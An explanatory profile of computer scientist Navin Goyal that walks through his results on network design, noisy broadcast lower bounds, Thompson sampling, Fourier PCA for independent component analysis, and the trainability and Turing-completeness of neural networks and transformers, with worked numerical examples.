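# Navin Goyal: from theoretical computer science to the study of transformers

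## Career from Rutgers to Microsoft Research India

Navin Goyal is an Indian computer scientist and a principal researcher at Microsoft Research India in Bangalore. He trained in theoretical computer science, which uses mathematical proof to establish what computation can and cannot do, and for more than a decade he published mainly in that field. Since 2018 he has also published on neural networks. Readers of research on transformers, the neural network design behind current language models, are most likely to see his name on papers about which patterns a transformer can recognise, how it generalises rules of grammar, and how it picks up a task from a prompt.

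A transformer turns each word or word fragment of a text into a list of numbers. In each layer, every position in the text then gathers information from other positions, drawing more from those more relevant to it. This operation is called attention. Training sets the network's weights, the many numbers that govern these steps. In-context learning happens after training, while the weights stay fixed. Given the prompt "cat: tac, dog: god, sun:", a capable model picks up the rule from the two examples and continues with "nus".

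One benchmark for such learning is the Bayesian predictor, which averages the hypotheses' predictions, weighting each by the hypothesis's probability given the data. No other predictor does better on average if the starting probabilities are right. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. After three heads in a row, the probability that it has two heads is 8/9, and a Bayesian predictor gives heads a probability of 17/18 on the next toss.

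### Rutgers, McGill and Georgia Tech

Goyal received his doctorate from Rutgers University in 2005, advised by Michael Saks. His thesis was about the limits that information theory places on computation in models such as communication protocols, according to the 2010 note in Theory of Computing's *About the Authors*. A Louis Bevier Fellowship from Rutgers helped pay for his research there, as Goyal and Saks (2010) acknowledge in a paper on computing with unreliable answers.

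Limits of this kind are called lower bounds, which are proofs that no method can solve a problem with fewer than a given number of steps, messages or samples. For example, finding the largest of n different numbers by comparing them in pairs takes at least n − 1 comparisons, because every number except the largest has to be the smaller one in at least one comparison. While at Rutgers, Goyal proved a much harder bound with Kindler and Saks in *Lower Bounds for the Noisy Broadcast Problem*, for processors that broadcast to one another over noisy channels.

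Goyal then held postdoctoral posts at McGill University in Montreal and at Georgia Tech in Atlanta, and obtained a result on network design at each. In 2009 he returned to India and joined Microsoft Research.

### The VPN conjecture

Neil Olver was a doctoral student at McGill when Goyal came, and Bruce Shepherd was one of Olver's two supervisors. In his thesis, *Robust Network Design*, Olver (2010) recalls that Goyal's arrival "sparked the serious push" on a problem that had been open for about a decade. Goyal, Olver and Shepherd published a proof in 2008.

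The problem concerns virtual private networks (VPNs). A company wants to connect its offices by reserving bandwidth on the links of a larger network, where each link has a price per unit. The company does not know in advance how much any office will send to any other, only a ceiling on each office's total traffic, an assumption that engineers call the hose model. It must fix one path for every pair of offices beforehand and buy enough bandwidth on each link for the worst pattern of traffic that the ceilings allow. The task is to choose the paths that minimize the total cost.

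Routing traffic through a hub can cost less than using a direct link between every pair of offices. For example, three offices might each have a traffic ceiling of one unit, with a link of price 1 between every pair. If each pair uses its direct link, all three links need a full unit of bandwidth, because any two offices might use their full allowance on each other, and the total cost is 3. If one office serves as a hub and the other two reach each other through it, two links of one unit are enough, and the total cost is 2. Neither link can overflow, because it carries only the traffic of the office it connects to the hub, which is at most one unit.

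The hub idea works on any network. The method tries every node as the hub, connects each office to it by a shortest path, and keeps the cheapest result. Fingerhut and colleagues in 1997, and Gupta and colleagues independently in 2001, showed that this result costs at most twice the optimum. Gupta's group also showed that it is the cheapest solution whose paths together form a tree, a network without loops. The VPN conjecture was that no solution is cheaper than the best tree, which would make the best hub solution optimal. Before 2008 researchers had proved it only for special cases, such as rings and networks of at most four nodes.

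Goyal, Olver and Shepherd built on a reformulation by Grandoni, Kaibel, Oriolo and Skutella. In the new problem, all k offices send a path to a single root, and a link that carries ℓ of those paths costs its price times the smaller of ℓ and k − ℓ, so a link that nearly all the paths use costs little. This rule makes sense on a tree because traffic over a link runs between the ℓ offices on one side and the k − ℓ on the other. With a ceiling of one unit per office, that traffic can never exceed the smaller group's total. Grandoni's group showed that the VPN conjecture would follow if the cheapest solution to this problem were always a tree.

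To prove that it is, the three divided the cost among the offices. Each office's share covers the lightly used links on its own path and the heavily used links (those that carry at least half of the paths) that its path avoids. A light link is therefore in ℓ shares and a heavy one in k − ℓ, so the shares add up to the total. The links in each share form a T-join, a set of links in which a specified set of nodes, and no others, touch an odd number of links. Replacing each share with the cheapest T-join on the same nodes cannot raise the total. The three then showed that these cheapest T-joins, laid on top of one another, contain separate paths from every office to some common node. The total is therefore at least the cost of connecting every office to that node by a shortest path, which is a hub solution.

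The theorem replaced a guarantee of "at most twice the optimum" with an exact and fast method, since a computer can try every hub. The journal version, *The VPN conjecture is true* (Goyal, Olver and Shepherd, 2013), also shows that the corresponding conjecture is false when traffic between two offices may split over several paths. In a later paper, the same three researchers found cases outside the hose model in which paths fixed in advance cost more than adaptive routing, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the network's size.

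A question Moses Charikar asked Goyal also led Olver to a more general model, which allows any traffic that a given tree could carry. The corresponding conjecture for that model was still open when *A note on hierarchical hubbing for a generalization of the VPN problem* (2014) appeared.

### Expanders from random spanning trees

The second result, from Georgia Tech, appeared in *Expanders via Random Spanning Trees* (Goyal, Rademacher and Vempala, 2008), which starts from a weakness of internet routing. Routers commonly send traffic along trees, which keeps their tables small. But when one link of a tree fails, some pairs of nodes lose contact until the routers compute new paths. Motiwala and colleagues had found in simulations that switching between a few different trees made routing nearly as reliable as the whole network would allow. Goyal and his coauthors wanted to know whether something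 similar holds in general.

They measured robustness by edge expansion, the smallest ratio of links leaving a group to nodes in the group, over all groups containing at most half the network's nodes. In an expander, this ratio stays above a fixed positive constant however large the network grows, so cutting off a large group always means breaking many links.

Their construction uses only random walks. A walk moves from node to node at random until it has visited every node, and the construction keeps each link that led to a new node. These links form a spanning tree, a tree that reaches all the nodes, and every possible spanning tree is equally likely. The construction repeats this independently and combines the trees. On a complete network, where every pair of nodes has a link, combining just two trees gives an expander with a probability that approaches 1 as the network grows.

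The guarantee is weaker for a network of n nodes with d links each. However the nodes are divided into two groups, the union of k random trees keeps at least a fraction 1/(α log n) of the links between the groups, where α is any constant with α(k − 1) ≥ 9d². The proof relies on links in a random spanning tree being negatively correlated, which means that a given set of links appears together no more often than it would if each link appeared independently. Standard probability bounds for independent events therefore still apply. The three also found expanders on which any fixed number of random trees loses a factor of about log n, so this construction cannot avoid the logarithm.

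The theorem is valuable for how its guarantee scales as networks grow, but it gives a network engineer little practical help. With three links per node and two trees, α has to be at least 81. In a network of a thousand nodes, the minimum number of links the formula guarantees across any division is then never more than three, and any two spanning trees already provide at least one.

The trees were also useful for sparsification, replacing a dense network with a thin one that has nearly the same total link weight across every division. Earlier methods needed on the order of n log n links. For random networks, two trees were enough, with fewer than 2n links, though the error factor was of order log n. A month later, Batson, Spielman and Srivastava (2008), in *Twice-Ramanujan Sparsifiers*, credited the spanning-tree method with "partial progress" and proved that every network has a good sparsifier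 whose size is proportional to n. With 4(n − 1) links, for instance, their sparsifier preserves the weight across every division to within a factor of nine. In a later version of their own paper, Goyal, Rademacher and Vempala call their contribution to sparsification "a modest step towards a simple algorithm". All three give Georgia Tech's College of Computing as their address in that version.

Goyal and Rademacher kept working together after both had left Atlanta. In *Lower Bounds for the Average and Smoothed Number of Pareto-Optima*, Brunsch, Goyal and colleagues (2014) studied choices with several conflicting goals, such as a train journey that should be both cheap and fast. They counted the Pareto-optimal options, meaning those for which any alternative that is better on one goal is worse on another. With n yes-or-no decisions and d goals whose values are random, the average number of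 Pareto-optimal options grows at least as fast as n to the power d − 1.

### Research interests and collaborators in India

Goyal's descriptions of his interests changed gradually. In his 2010 note in Theory of Computing, he described himself as "easily excited about many research topics" and still drawn to the interplay between computation and information. In his 2014 note in the paper by Brunsch and colleagues, he listed only theoretical computer science. In the undated abstract for his talk *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem and Thompson Sampling*, he introduces himself as a member of the laboratory's Algorithms Group who also likes algorithmic problems that arise directly in practice.

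His publications cover a wide range of subjects. *Navin Goyal*, a bibliography of his computer-science papers, includes work on protein docking (2004), metabolic networks (2010) and forecasting the audience for search advertisements (2013). Other theorists know him for his theorems, including those in his analyses of Thompson sampling, a method for making repeated choices under uncertainty, and Fourier PCA, a method for separating mixed signals.

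On his current profile page, Microsoft's *Navin Goyal*, he lists both AI and theoretical computer science. Under AI he names natural language understanding and reasoning. He puts deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, under theory, but his stated aim is practical. He wants to understand deep learning across its forms, from simple feedforward networks to generative models, "which I hope would result in designing better models". The first paper on neural networks in his bibliography is from 2018, and the first on transformers is from 2020. He also kept publishing in his older fields, including a 2022 paper on statistical models of cause and effect.

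Goyal has also helped organise a series of public AI seminars that Microsoft Research runs with the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Microsoft Research (2022) lists him on the five-person organising committee with Chiranjib Bhattacharyya, Ravi Kannan, Sriram Rajamani and Manik Varma. Speakers in 2022 and 2023 included Andrew Zisserman on video analysis, Jason Weston on dialogue systems and Michael I. Jordan on the border between machine learning and economics.

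Much of Goyal's recent work has come out of advising junior researchers. One of them, Madhur Panwar, joined the laboratory as a research fellow in August 2022, after a year as a software engineer at Adobe. Panwar's CV of March 2024 describes two projects under Goyal. One compares in-context learning in transformers with the Bayesian predictor. The other trains small language models on invented worlds in which people hand objects to one another, and examines how the models keep track of who has what.

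Theoretical computer scientists usually list authors alphabetically, as in Goyal, Olver and Shepherd or Goyal, Rademacher and Vempala, so Goyal's place at the front of these earlier papers doesn't show how much of the work he did. In machine learning, the first author usually led the project, and the last is often a senior adviser. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, which came out of Panwar's first project, lists Panwar and Kabir Ahuja first, with a note that they contributed equally, and Goyal last.

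## Theorems on noisy communication, Thompson sampling and mixed signals

In much of his theoretical work, Goyal has studied how much data a task requires when the data are noisy or incomplete. His theorems cover messages garbled in transmission, choices between options with uncertain rewards, and recordings in which several signals overlap.

### Noisy broadcast

The lower bound that Goyal proved at Rutgers with Guy Kindler and Michael Saks concerns n processors that each hold one private bit. A receiver must learn all n bits correctly with probability at least 2/3. At each step, one processor broadcasts a single bit to everyone else, but each listener independently receives the wrong value with a fixed probability ε below 1/2.

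In the obvious protocol, every processor repeats its bit and the receiver takes a majority vote on each bit. With a fixed number of repetitions, some of the n votes would almost certainly be wrong when n is large, so the chance of error in each vote has to fall to about 1/n. That takes on the order of log n repetitions per processor, or n log n broadcasts in all. In 1988 Robert Gallager found a protocol that needs only on the order of n log log n broadcasts, because it uses what the processors hear from one another. Small groups first share their bits among themselves, with about log log n repetitions each, and then jointly send the receiver the group's bits in an error-correcting code. For a million processors, log n is about 20 in base 2, and log log n is a little over 4.

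For 17 years, nobody knew whether a better protocol could use only a constant number of broadcasts per processor. Goyal and colleagues showed that none can, because for every noise level ε and all sufficiently large n, any protocol needs at least n ln ln n / (20 ln(1/ε)) broadcasts. Gallager's protocol is therefore optimal up to a constant factor.

Broadcast protocols are hard to analyse directly because each processor receives a different corrupted version of the messages. The three therefore translated the problem into a model with a single investigator, the generalized noisy decision tree. The investigator has copies of the whole input, each with its own random errors, and at every step may ask any yes-or-no question about one copy. They proved that finding the input this way takes on the order of n log n questions.

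They then converted any protocol with an average of r broadcasts per processor into a tree with 3rn questions. The conversion replaces a processor's repeated broadcasts of its bit with one much cleaner copy, which has an error probability of about ε to the power 4r. Cleaner copies make the investigator's task easier by a factor that grows exponentially with r. The second logarithm arises because r only has to reach the order of log log n for this factor to cancel the log n.

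To prove the bound for trees, they followed the beliefs of an observer who applies Bayes' rule after each answer. The observer's best final guess is the most probable input, and the probability of that input is the chance that the guess is right. So they only had to show that the true input's probability stays below 1/3 when the observer gets too few answers. That probability is hard to track because it can rise slowly for many steps and then jump.

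The three instead compared the true input with its n neighbours, the inputs that differ from it in a single bit. For each neighbour, they took the logarithm of how much likelier the answers are under the true input than under the neighbour, and they averaged these logarithms. To succeed, the investigator has to raise this average to about ln n. One yes-or-no question about a noisy copy cannot separate the true input from many neighbours at once, so it raises the average by at most a constant divided by n in expectation. Reaching ln n therefore takes on the order of n ln n questions.

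The theorem settles how fast the required number of broadcasts grows, but it is of little use for networks of realistic size. With a 10% error rate, the formula exceeds the trivial bound of n broadcasts only when ln n is greater than 10²⁰. The theorem also concerns the hardest task in this model. Other researchers had already shown that a number of broadcasts proportional to n is enough to find the majority value, or to check whether any bit is 1. In the 2007 journal version, Goyal and colleagues added a protocol of that length for counting the ones. They also extended the n log log n lower bound to majority and similar yes-or-no functions, when the receiver's permitted error probability shrinks as a power of n.

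### Thompson sampling

Bayes' rule, which was used in the proof for the broadcast problem, is part of the algorithm in Thompson sampling. Suppose a doctor has several treatments with unknown success rates and must choose one for each new patient. Trying a little-used treatment yields information, but the patient may miss out on a better one. Mathematicians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines. In 1933 William Thompson proposed choosing each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far.

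When every result is a success or a failure, Thompson sampling gives an option with S successes and F failures the distribution Beta(S + 1, F + 1). This distribution describes how plausible each success rate is after those results, if all rates were equally plausible at the start. The algorithm draws one random rate from each option's distribution and picks the option with the highest draw.

Suppose treatment A has had three successes and one failure, and treatment B no successes and one failure. Their distributions are Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 2/3, and Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 1/3. If the draws are 0.55 for A and 0.62 for B, the next patient gets B. The probability that B gets the higher draw is 1/7, which is also the probability that B is the better treatment given these results. If B then succeeds, its distribution becomes Beta(2, 2) and its chance of selection next time doubles to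 2/7, while a failure changes the distribution to Beta(1, 3) and halves the chance to 1/14.

By 2011 several experiments had shown that the method worked well, and Microsoft used the idea to predict clicks on search advertisements. But the known theoretical guarantees implied only that the average regret per choice tends to zero, where regret is the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best option.

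Goyal took up the question with Shipra Agrawal, a colleague in Bangalore. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) proved the first logarithmic bound. For two options whose success rates differ by Δ, the expected regret over T choices is at most of the order of ln T/Δ + 1/Δ³. For N options, it is at most of the order of (Σ 1/Δₐ²)² ln T, where Δₐ is the gap between option a and the best option, and the sum runs over the inferior options. Logarithmic growth is slow, since ln T only doubles as T goes from a thousand to a million. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that no consistently good method can improve on logarithmic growth by more than a constant factor.

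The guarantee also covers rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. After a reward of 0.7, for example, a modified version of the algorithm tosses a coin with a 70% chance of success and records the outcome.

Proofs for upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms did not carry over to Thompson sampling. UCB algorithms add a bonus to the estimate of any rarely tried option, so an option with bad luck early on soon gets another chance. Thompson sampling has no such bonus, so it may keep choosing the worse option for a long time after the better one starts badly. Agrawal and Goyal bounded the wait until the better option is chosen again. Once the worse option has been tried 24 ln T/Δ² times, its draws stay close to its true success rate, and the algorithm picks the better option whenever that option's draw exceeds roughly this rate. If this happens with probability p at each step, the expected wait is 1/p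 − 1 steps. Averaging this over the better option's possible records of success and failure gives the bound.

The constants in this proof are large. With a gap of Δ = 0.1 and T = 10,000 choices, 24 ln T/Δ² is more than 22,000 trials, over twice the number of choices. The dependence on the gaps was also far from optimal for more than two options.

Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, called the result "a major breakthrough" and then found the exact rate at which regret grows for success-or-failure rewards. They proved that for any ε > 0 the regret is at most (1 + ε) Σ Δₐ(ln T + ln ln T)/K(μₐ, μ*), plus a constant that depends on ε and the success rates. Here μ* is the best success rate, μₐ is the success rate of option a, and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily the two rates can be told apart from data. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, the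 leading term matches Lai and Robbins's lower bound, including the constant.

A few months later, Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, obtained the same leading term with a different proof. They also proved a bound that does not depend on the gaps, showing that the regret is at most of the order of √(NT ln T). Bounds with Δ in the denominator become useless when two options are almost equally good, even though choosing the wrong one then adds very little regret. Options whose gap is below some cut-off δ add at most δT regret altogether, while each of the others adds at most on the order of ln T/δ. Setting δ = √(N ln T/T) balances the two amounts and gives √(NT ln T). No algorithm can guarantee less than the order of √(NT), so the bound is within a factor of order √(ln T) of the best possible. This answered a question that Olivier Chapelle and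 Lihong Li had posed earlier in 2012.

The new proof was also simpler. Except on rare steps when a given inferior option looks unusually good, the probability of choosing it is at most (1 − p)/p times the probability of choosing the best option, where p is the chance that the best option's draw exceeds a threshold between the two success rates. As the best option is tried more often, p approaches 1 and inferior choices become rare.

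The 2017 journal version, *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, adds a variant that uses normal distributions instead of Beta distributions. The variant's regret is at most of order √(NT ln N), and Agrawal and Goyal proved that the variant can do no better in the worst case.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) includes the √(NT ln T) theorem among the first minimax bounds for Thompson sampling, which hold for the worst possible set of success rates. *MINTS* (2026) borrows from the 2017 version of the analysis in its regret proof for a new variant of the algorithm.

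*Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) proves that, on average, Thompson sampling picks an option other than the best one at most twice as often as any other policy does. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 produced the proof. The theorem compares Thompson sampling with the best possible learner, whereas regret measures the loss against someone who knew the best option all along. The average is over a prior distribution in which the options are independent, while Agrawal and Goyal's bounds hold for any fixed success rates.

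### Fourier PCA

In independent component analysis (ICA), several sensors each record a weighted sum of signals from independent sources, such as people talking at once. The weights form a mixing matrix A with one column per source. The task is to recover A, up to the order and signs of its columns, from samples of x = As, where s holds the unknown source values. In underdetermined ICA there are more sources than sensors. Goyal, Vempala and Xiao (2014), in *Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition*, gave the first algorithm for this case proven to need only polynomial time and polynomially many samples.

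The name refers to principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of finding directions in data. PCA takes the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which describes how the measurements vary together. These eigenvectors are the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. Given random points from a rotated box with sides of different lengths, PCA finds the axes of the box. If a linear transformation has also sheared the box, PCA fails because it can only find perpendicular directions, and the edges are no longer perpendicular. Rescaling the data to equal variance in every direction turns the sheared box into a rotated cube. But a cube has the same covariance matrix in every orientation, so PCA cannot find the rotation. Earlier ICA algorithms found it from fourth moments, averages of fourth powers, which vary with direction.

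No method can succeed if more than one source is Gaussian, meaning that its values follow the bell curve. Two independent Gaussian sources with equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so every pair of perpendicular directions fits the data equally well. ICA therefore depends on departures from the bell curve, which can be measured with combinations of moments called cumulants. The first two cumulants are the mean and the variance, and all later ones are zero for a Gaussian. Most earlier algorithms with guarantees needed every source to have a nonzero fourth cumulant, whereas Fourier PCA can work with a later one.

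The method uses the characteristic function φ(u) = E[exp(iu·x)], the average of a complex wave over the data, where u is a vector that the algorithm can choose. For independent sources φ is a product with one factor per source, so its logarithm ψ is a sum with one term per source. The second derivatives of ψ at the point u then form the matrix

D²ψ(u) = A D(u) Aᵀ,

where D(u) is diagonal, with one number for each source. At u = 0 this is the ordinary covariance matrix, apart from its sign. At any other point it is the covariance matrix of the data after each sample x has received the complex weight exp(iu·x).

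When there are as many sources as sensors, it is enough to estimate this matrix at two random points, u and v. Both matrices contain the same A, and only their diagonal parts differ. Multiplying the first by the inverse of the second gives A D(u) D(v)⁻¹ A⁻¹, whose eigenvectors are the columns of A, whether or not those columns are perpendicular. The eigenvalues are the ratios of the diagonal numbers, and they must all differ, because any combination of eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue is also an eigenvector. A Gaussian source has the same second derivative at every point, so its ratio is always 1. The method still works with one Gaussian source, but two would share an eigenvalue, which creates the same ambiguity as the round cloud.

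For other sources, the random choice of points makes ties unlikely. Near zero, each diagonal number is approximately a polynomial in a random quantity, and Goyal and colleagues proved that such a polynomial is rarely very close to any particular value.

This calculation fails when there are more sources than sensors, because A then has no inverse and an n × n matrix has at most n independent eigenvectors. The three researchers used higher derivatives instead. The fourth derivatives of ψ form a tensor, here an array with four indices. It is a sum with one term per source, each a multiple of the fourfold product of that source's column with itself. Splitting a single tensor into such terms is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. The problem is much easier with two tensors that have the same columns but different coefficients. Once each tensor is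 flattened into an n² × n² matrix, the eigenvector calculation works again, with each column a replaced by the outer product aaᵀ (a table of all products of two entries of a) written out as a list.

For example, three sources might reach two sensors with the mixing columns below. The columns are linearly dependent because the third is the sum of the first two, divided by √2.

| Mixing column | Flattened outer product |
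|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| (1, 1)/√2 | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) |

The flattened products are linearly independent, since only the last has nonzero middle entries. Suppose the three sources' fourth derivatives are 12, 6 and 4 at one random point, and 4, 3 and 4 at the other. The first flattened matrix then has 13 in the top left corner, 7 in the bottom right and 1 everywhere else. The second has 5 and 4 in those corners and 1 everywhere else. Multiplying the first by the inverse of the second, within the three-dimensional space they span, gives a matrix with eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1. Its eigenvectors are the three lists in the table. Folding (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) back into a 2 × 2 square and rescaling one of its columns to length 1 gives (1, 1)/√2, the third mixing column.

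The ratios can differ in this way only if the sources have nonzero cumulants beyond the fourth. Every non-Gaussian source with finite moments has such cumulants, because, by a theorem of Marcinkiewicz, only a Gaussian has finitely many nonzero cumulants.

The outer product aaᵀ is symmetric, so it has at most n(n + 1)/2 different entries. Fourth derivatives can therefore separate at most n(n + 1)/2 sources, which is 3 for two sensors and 55 for ten. Higher derivatives can separate more. As long as no two columns are parallel, the products become linearly independent at some order.

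The method also tolerates Gaussian noise of unknown covariance at the sensors. The noise adds the same matrix to the second derivatives at every point, so subtracting the matrix of second derivatives at u = 0 removes it. The noise does not affect third or higher derivatives.

The guarantee requires an enormous amount of data. With n sources and n sensors, the sample bound grows as n to the power 2k² + 2, where k is chosen so that every source has a clearly nonzero cumulant of order between 3 and k. When k = 4 the power is 34, so doubling the number of sources multiplies the bound by about 17 billion. The proof gives only an upper bound, so the algorithm may need far fewer samples in practice.

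### Gaussian mixtures and heavy tails

Fourier PCA can also recover the clusters in a Gaussian mixture, where every data point comes from one of several Gaussian clusters. Goyal, Vempala and Xiao applied their method to mixtures of fewer than n round clusters in n dimensions, with linearly independent centres. Hsu and Kakade already had an algorithm for this case, but the new one also handles Gaussian noise.

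In *The More, the Merrier* (2013), Goyal and his coauthors used underdetermined ICA to handle many more clusters. Their method adds up a Poisson-distributed number of data points, which makes the counts from different clusters independent. These counts serve as the sources, and the cluster centres are the columns of the mixing matrix. The spread within the clusters acts as Gaussian noise, and the method adds extra noise to make the total size the same for every draw. The number of clusters can be any fixed power of the dimension, provided all the clusters have the same known covariance and their centres meet a non-degeneracy condition.

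The paper calls this a "blessing of dimensionality", since in low dimensions two mixtures with many clusters can be almost impossible to tell apart. Joseph Anderson, one of the coauthors, describes in his thesis *Geometric Methods for Robust Data Analysis in High Dimension* (2017) how the reduction turns these hard mixtures into hard cases of underdetermined ICA. With few sensors, the number of samples needed therefore grows exponentially in the worst case.

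This is a separate question from whether unlimited data would determine the mixing matrix, for which Wang and Seigal (2024) found an exact condition in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*. Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, showed that even when the matrix is identifiable, estimating it can take a very large number of samples. They considered two sensors with equally spaced mixing columns and assumed that everything except a common rotation was known. For ten sources with a particular non-Gaussian distribution, finding the rotation angle to within 4.5 degrees with 75% reliability takes at least about 60 million samples, and the requirement grows exponentially with the number of sources. Fourier PCA's guarantee is consistent with this, because its sample bound also rises as the products of the columns come closer to linear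 dependence. Ten columns in two dimensions become linearly independent only as ninefold products, so the algorithm would need eighteenth derivatives.

*Heavy-tailed Independent Component Analysis* (Anderson, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) extended the method to sources with extreme values so frequent that the fourth moment, or even the variance, is infinite. Financial models use such distributions for rare catastrophes. Discarding all points outside some ball would make the moments finite, but it would also make the sources dependent, since a large value of one would then rule out a large value of another.

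Anderson and his coauthors instead keep each point x with probability exp(−|x|²/R²), for a suitable radius R. If the mixing is a pure rotation, this probability is a product of one factor per source, so the sources stay independent. All their moments also become finite, and Fourier PCA can then recover the rotation. Any other mixing must first be reduced to a rotation, normally with the covariance matrix, which may not exist here. The researchers replace it with a matrix computed from the centroid body, a convex shape defined by the data's average absolute value in each direction. This step needs finite moments of order 1 + γ for some γ > 0, slightly more than a finite mean. The exponent in the sample bound is of order 1/γ, so the guarantee weakens as γ approaches zero.

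## Theorems about neural networks and transformers

One of Goyal's early papers on neural networks studies how many steps a method needs and which properties of the data determine that number. These questions are much like those in his older work.

### Activation functions

Each unit of a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so its graph has a kink at zero. Others, such as the S-shaped tanh, are smooth. Practitioners had found by trial and error that some activation functions work better than others, but there was little theory to explain why. In *Effect of Activation Functions on the Training of Overparametrized Neural Nets*, Panigrahi, Shetty and Goyal (2019) examined how the choice affects the speed of training.

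They studied a network with one hidden layer,

F(x) = (1/√m) Σ aₖ φ(wₖ·x),

where φ is the activation function and the sum runs over m units. Training adjusts the weights wₖ in small steps that reduce the error on n examples, while the aₖ keep their random starting values. The proofs assume that every example is a vector of length 1, that no two examples are nearly parallel, and that the network is overparametrized, with far more units than examples.

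In such a wide network the weights hardly move during training, and an n × n matrix G determines how fast the error shrinks. Its entry for examples i and j measures how much a step that improves the fit to example i also changes the output for example j. The error splits into n parts, one for each eigenvector of G. The part with eigenvalue λ shrinks like exp(−λt) over training time t, so the smallest eigenvalue limits how fast the total error falls.

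Before this paper, researchers had a useful lower bound on that eigenvalue only for ReLU. Panigrahi and colleagues proved one for activations with a kink, including those whose slope is continuous but whose second derivative jumps. For ReLU, they showed that the smallest eigenvalue is at least of order (δ/ln n)^1.5, where δ measures how far the examples are from being parallel. This bound barely falls as the number of examples, n, grows.

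Training can be much slower with smooth activations when the examples lie in a space of few dimensions. In the extreme case, φ(z) = z², the network's output is a quadratic form in x, which has only three coefficients if the examples lie in a plane. The outputs on any four such examples therefore satisfy a linear relation that doesn't depend on the weights, so training cannot fit labels that violate it. Almost the same thing happens with tanh, which is not a polynomial but has a slope that polynomials approximate very well. If the examples span d dimensions, with d at most of order (ln n)^0.75, the smallest eigenvalue is at most exp(−c·n^(1/2d)) for some constant c. A kink in the activation helps because the slope jumps there, and polynomials approximate jumps badly.

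The disadvantage disappears when the network has enough layers or the data have enough dimensions. The proof for high-dimensional data assumes that every example has a little random noise added to it, and it adapts an argument about tensors from *The More, the Merrier*.

In a test on 10 or 50 points from a circle, a network with a million units fitted random labels much faster with ReLU than with tanh, as the theory predicts. On 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, ReLU again had the largest eigenvalues, but tanh did about as well as ELU, an activation with a jump in its second derivative. This is consistent with the theory because the photographs span many dimensions.

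These networks differ greatly from those in use. The guarantee of fast training with ReLU requires on the order of n⁶/δ⁶ units. For 10,000 images and δ = 0.1, roughly the value the researchers measured on the photographs, that is 10³⁰ units. Their own network had 100,000. The guarantee also requires a very small learning rate. When they trained both layers in a more ordinary way, G changed considerably, and the theory covered only the first few steps. In practice, smooth activations such as swish often outperform ReLU.

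In *Learning and Generalization in RNNs* (2021), Panigrahi and Goyal extended this kind of analysis to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary, the hidden state, from each step to the next.

### Turing-completeness

Training speed matters only if the network can do the task at all. This ability is usually measured against the Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules. A family of networks is Turing-complete if, for every Turing machine, some network in the family computes the same results. In 1992 Siegelmann and Sontag proved that recurrent networks are Turing-complete, and in 2019 Pérez and colleagues proved the same for transformers.

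*On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling* (Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal, 2020) gives a simpler proof for transformers. It shows that a transformer can simulate any recurrent network, so the result follows from the 1992 theorem. The proof uses the original transformer design, in which an encoder reads the whole input and a decoder then produces vectors one at a time, using each new vector as part of the input for the next.

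After t symbols, the decoder's latest vector contains the recurrent network's hidden state and the number t + 1. Attention gives the input symbol at position i the score −|i − (t + 1)|, which is highest at i = t + 1, so the decoder retrieves the next symbol. The feedforward network, the part of a layer that works on one position at a time, combines this symbol with the old hidden state to compute the new one. The decoder outputs the new state with the number t + 2, and the cycle repeats. When the input runs out, the highest score stays at the end marker, and the decoder can keep computing for as long as the Turing machine would.

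The result also holds without position numbers, if a mask stops each position from attending to later ones. The decoder then tracks each symbol's fraction of the input so far. After a start marker, an a and a b, the fractions of a and b are both 1/3. If another b follows, they become 1/4 and 1/2. Only the current symbol's fraction rises, which is enough to identify it.

The three researchers then asked which components the transformer could do without. It needs the attention from decoder to encoder, which is its only access to the input, and the decoder's feedforward network, which does the computing. Less obviously, it also needs the residual connection around that attention, which adds what went into the attention step to what comes out. The proof uses hard attention, which averages only the highest-scoring positions. Without the residual connection, the output of the attention step is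 always an average over some group of the n input vectors. There are only 2ⁿ − 1 such groups, so the decoder loses most of what it has computed so far.

Engineers had introduced residual connections to make deep networks easier to train, so their role in the proof was a surprise. A small experiment supported the finding. Given a number, a transformer had to output the next five. The full model scored 100. Without the residual connection that the proof needs, the model scored 0, and when given 42 it answered "27 27 27 27 27". Without a different residual connection, which the proof does not need, it scored 99.8. In German-to-English translation, removing the essential connection lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 32.9 to 24.1. Removing the inessential one lowered it to 30.6, so part of the first drop probably occurred because the model was harder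 to train.

The main objection to the theorem is that it requires unlimited precision. The recurrent network keeps the whole tape in the digits of a few numbers, so a longer tape needs more digits, but language models usually calculate with 16 bits or fewer.

Later proofs mostly avoid this by keeping the tape in the model's output. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) traces many of these proofs' techniques to Pérez and colleagues, whose decoder records the machine's state, the symbol written and the head's movement at every step. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), Kolaitis and Sengupta explain how a model can read the tape back from such a record. The model adds up the head's movements to get the current position, finds the last time the head was there, and takes the symbol written then.

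This needs only enough bits to number the steps, about 20 bits for a million steps. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025), Jiang, Hahn and colleagues proved the result for softmax attention, which is the kind used in practice and gives every position some weight.

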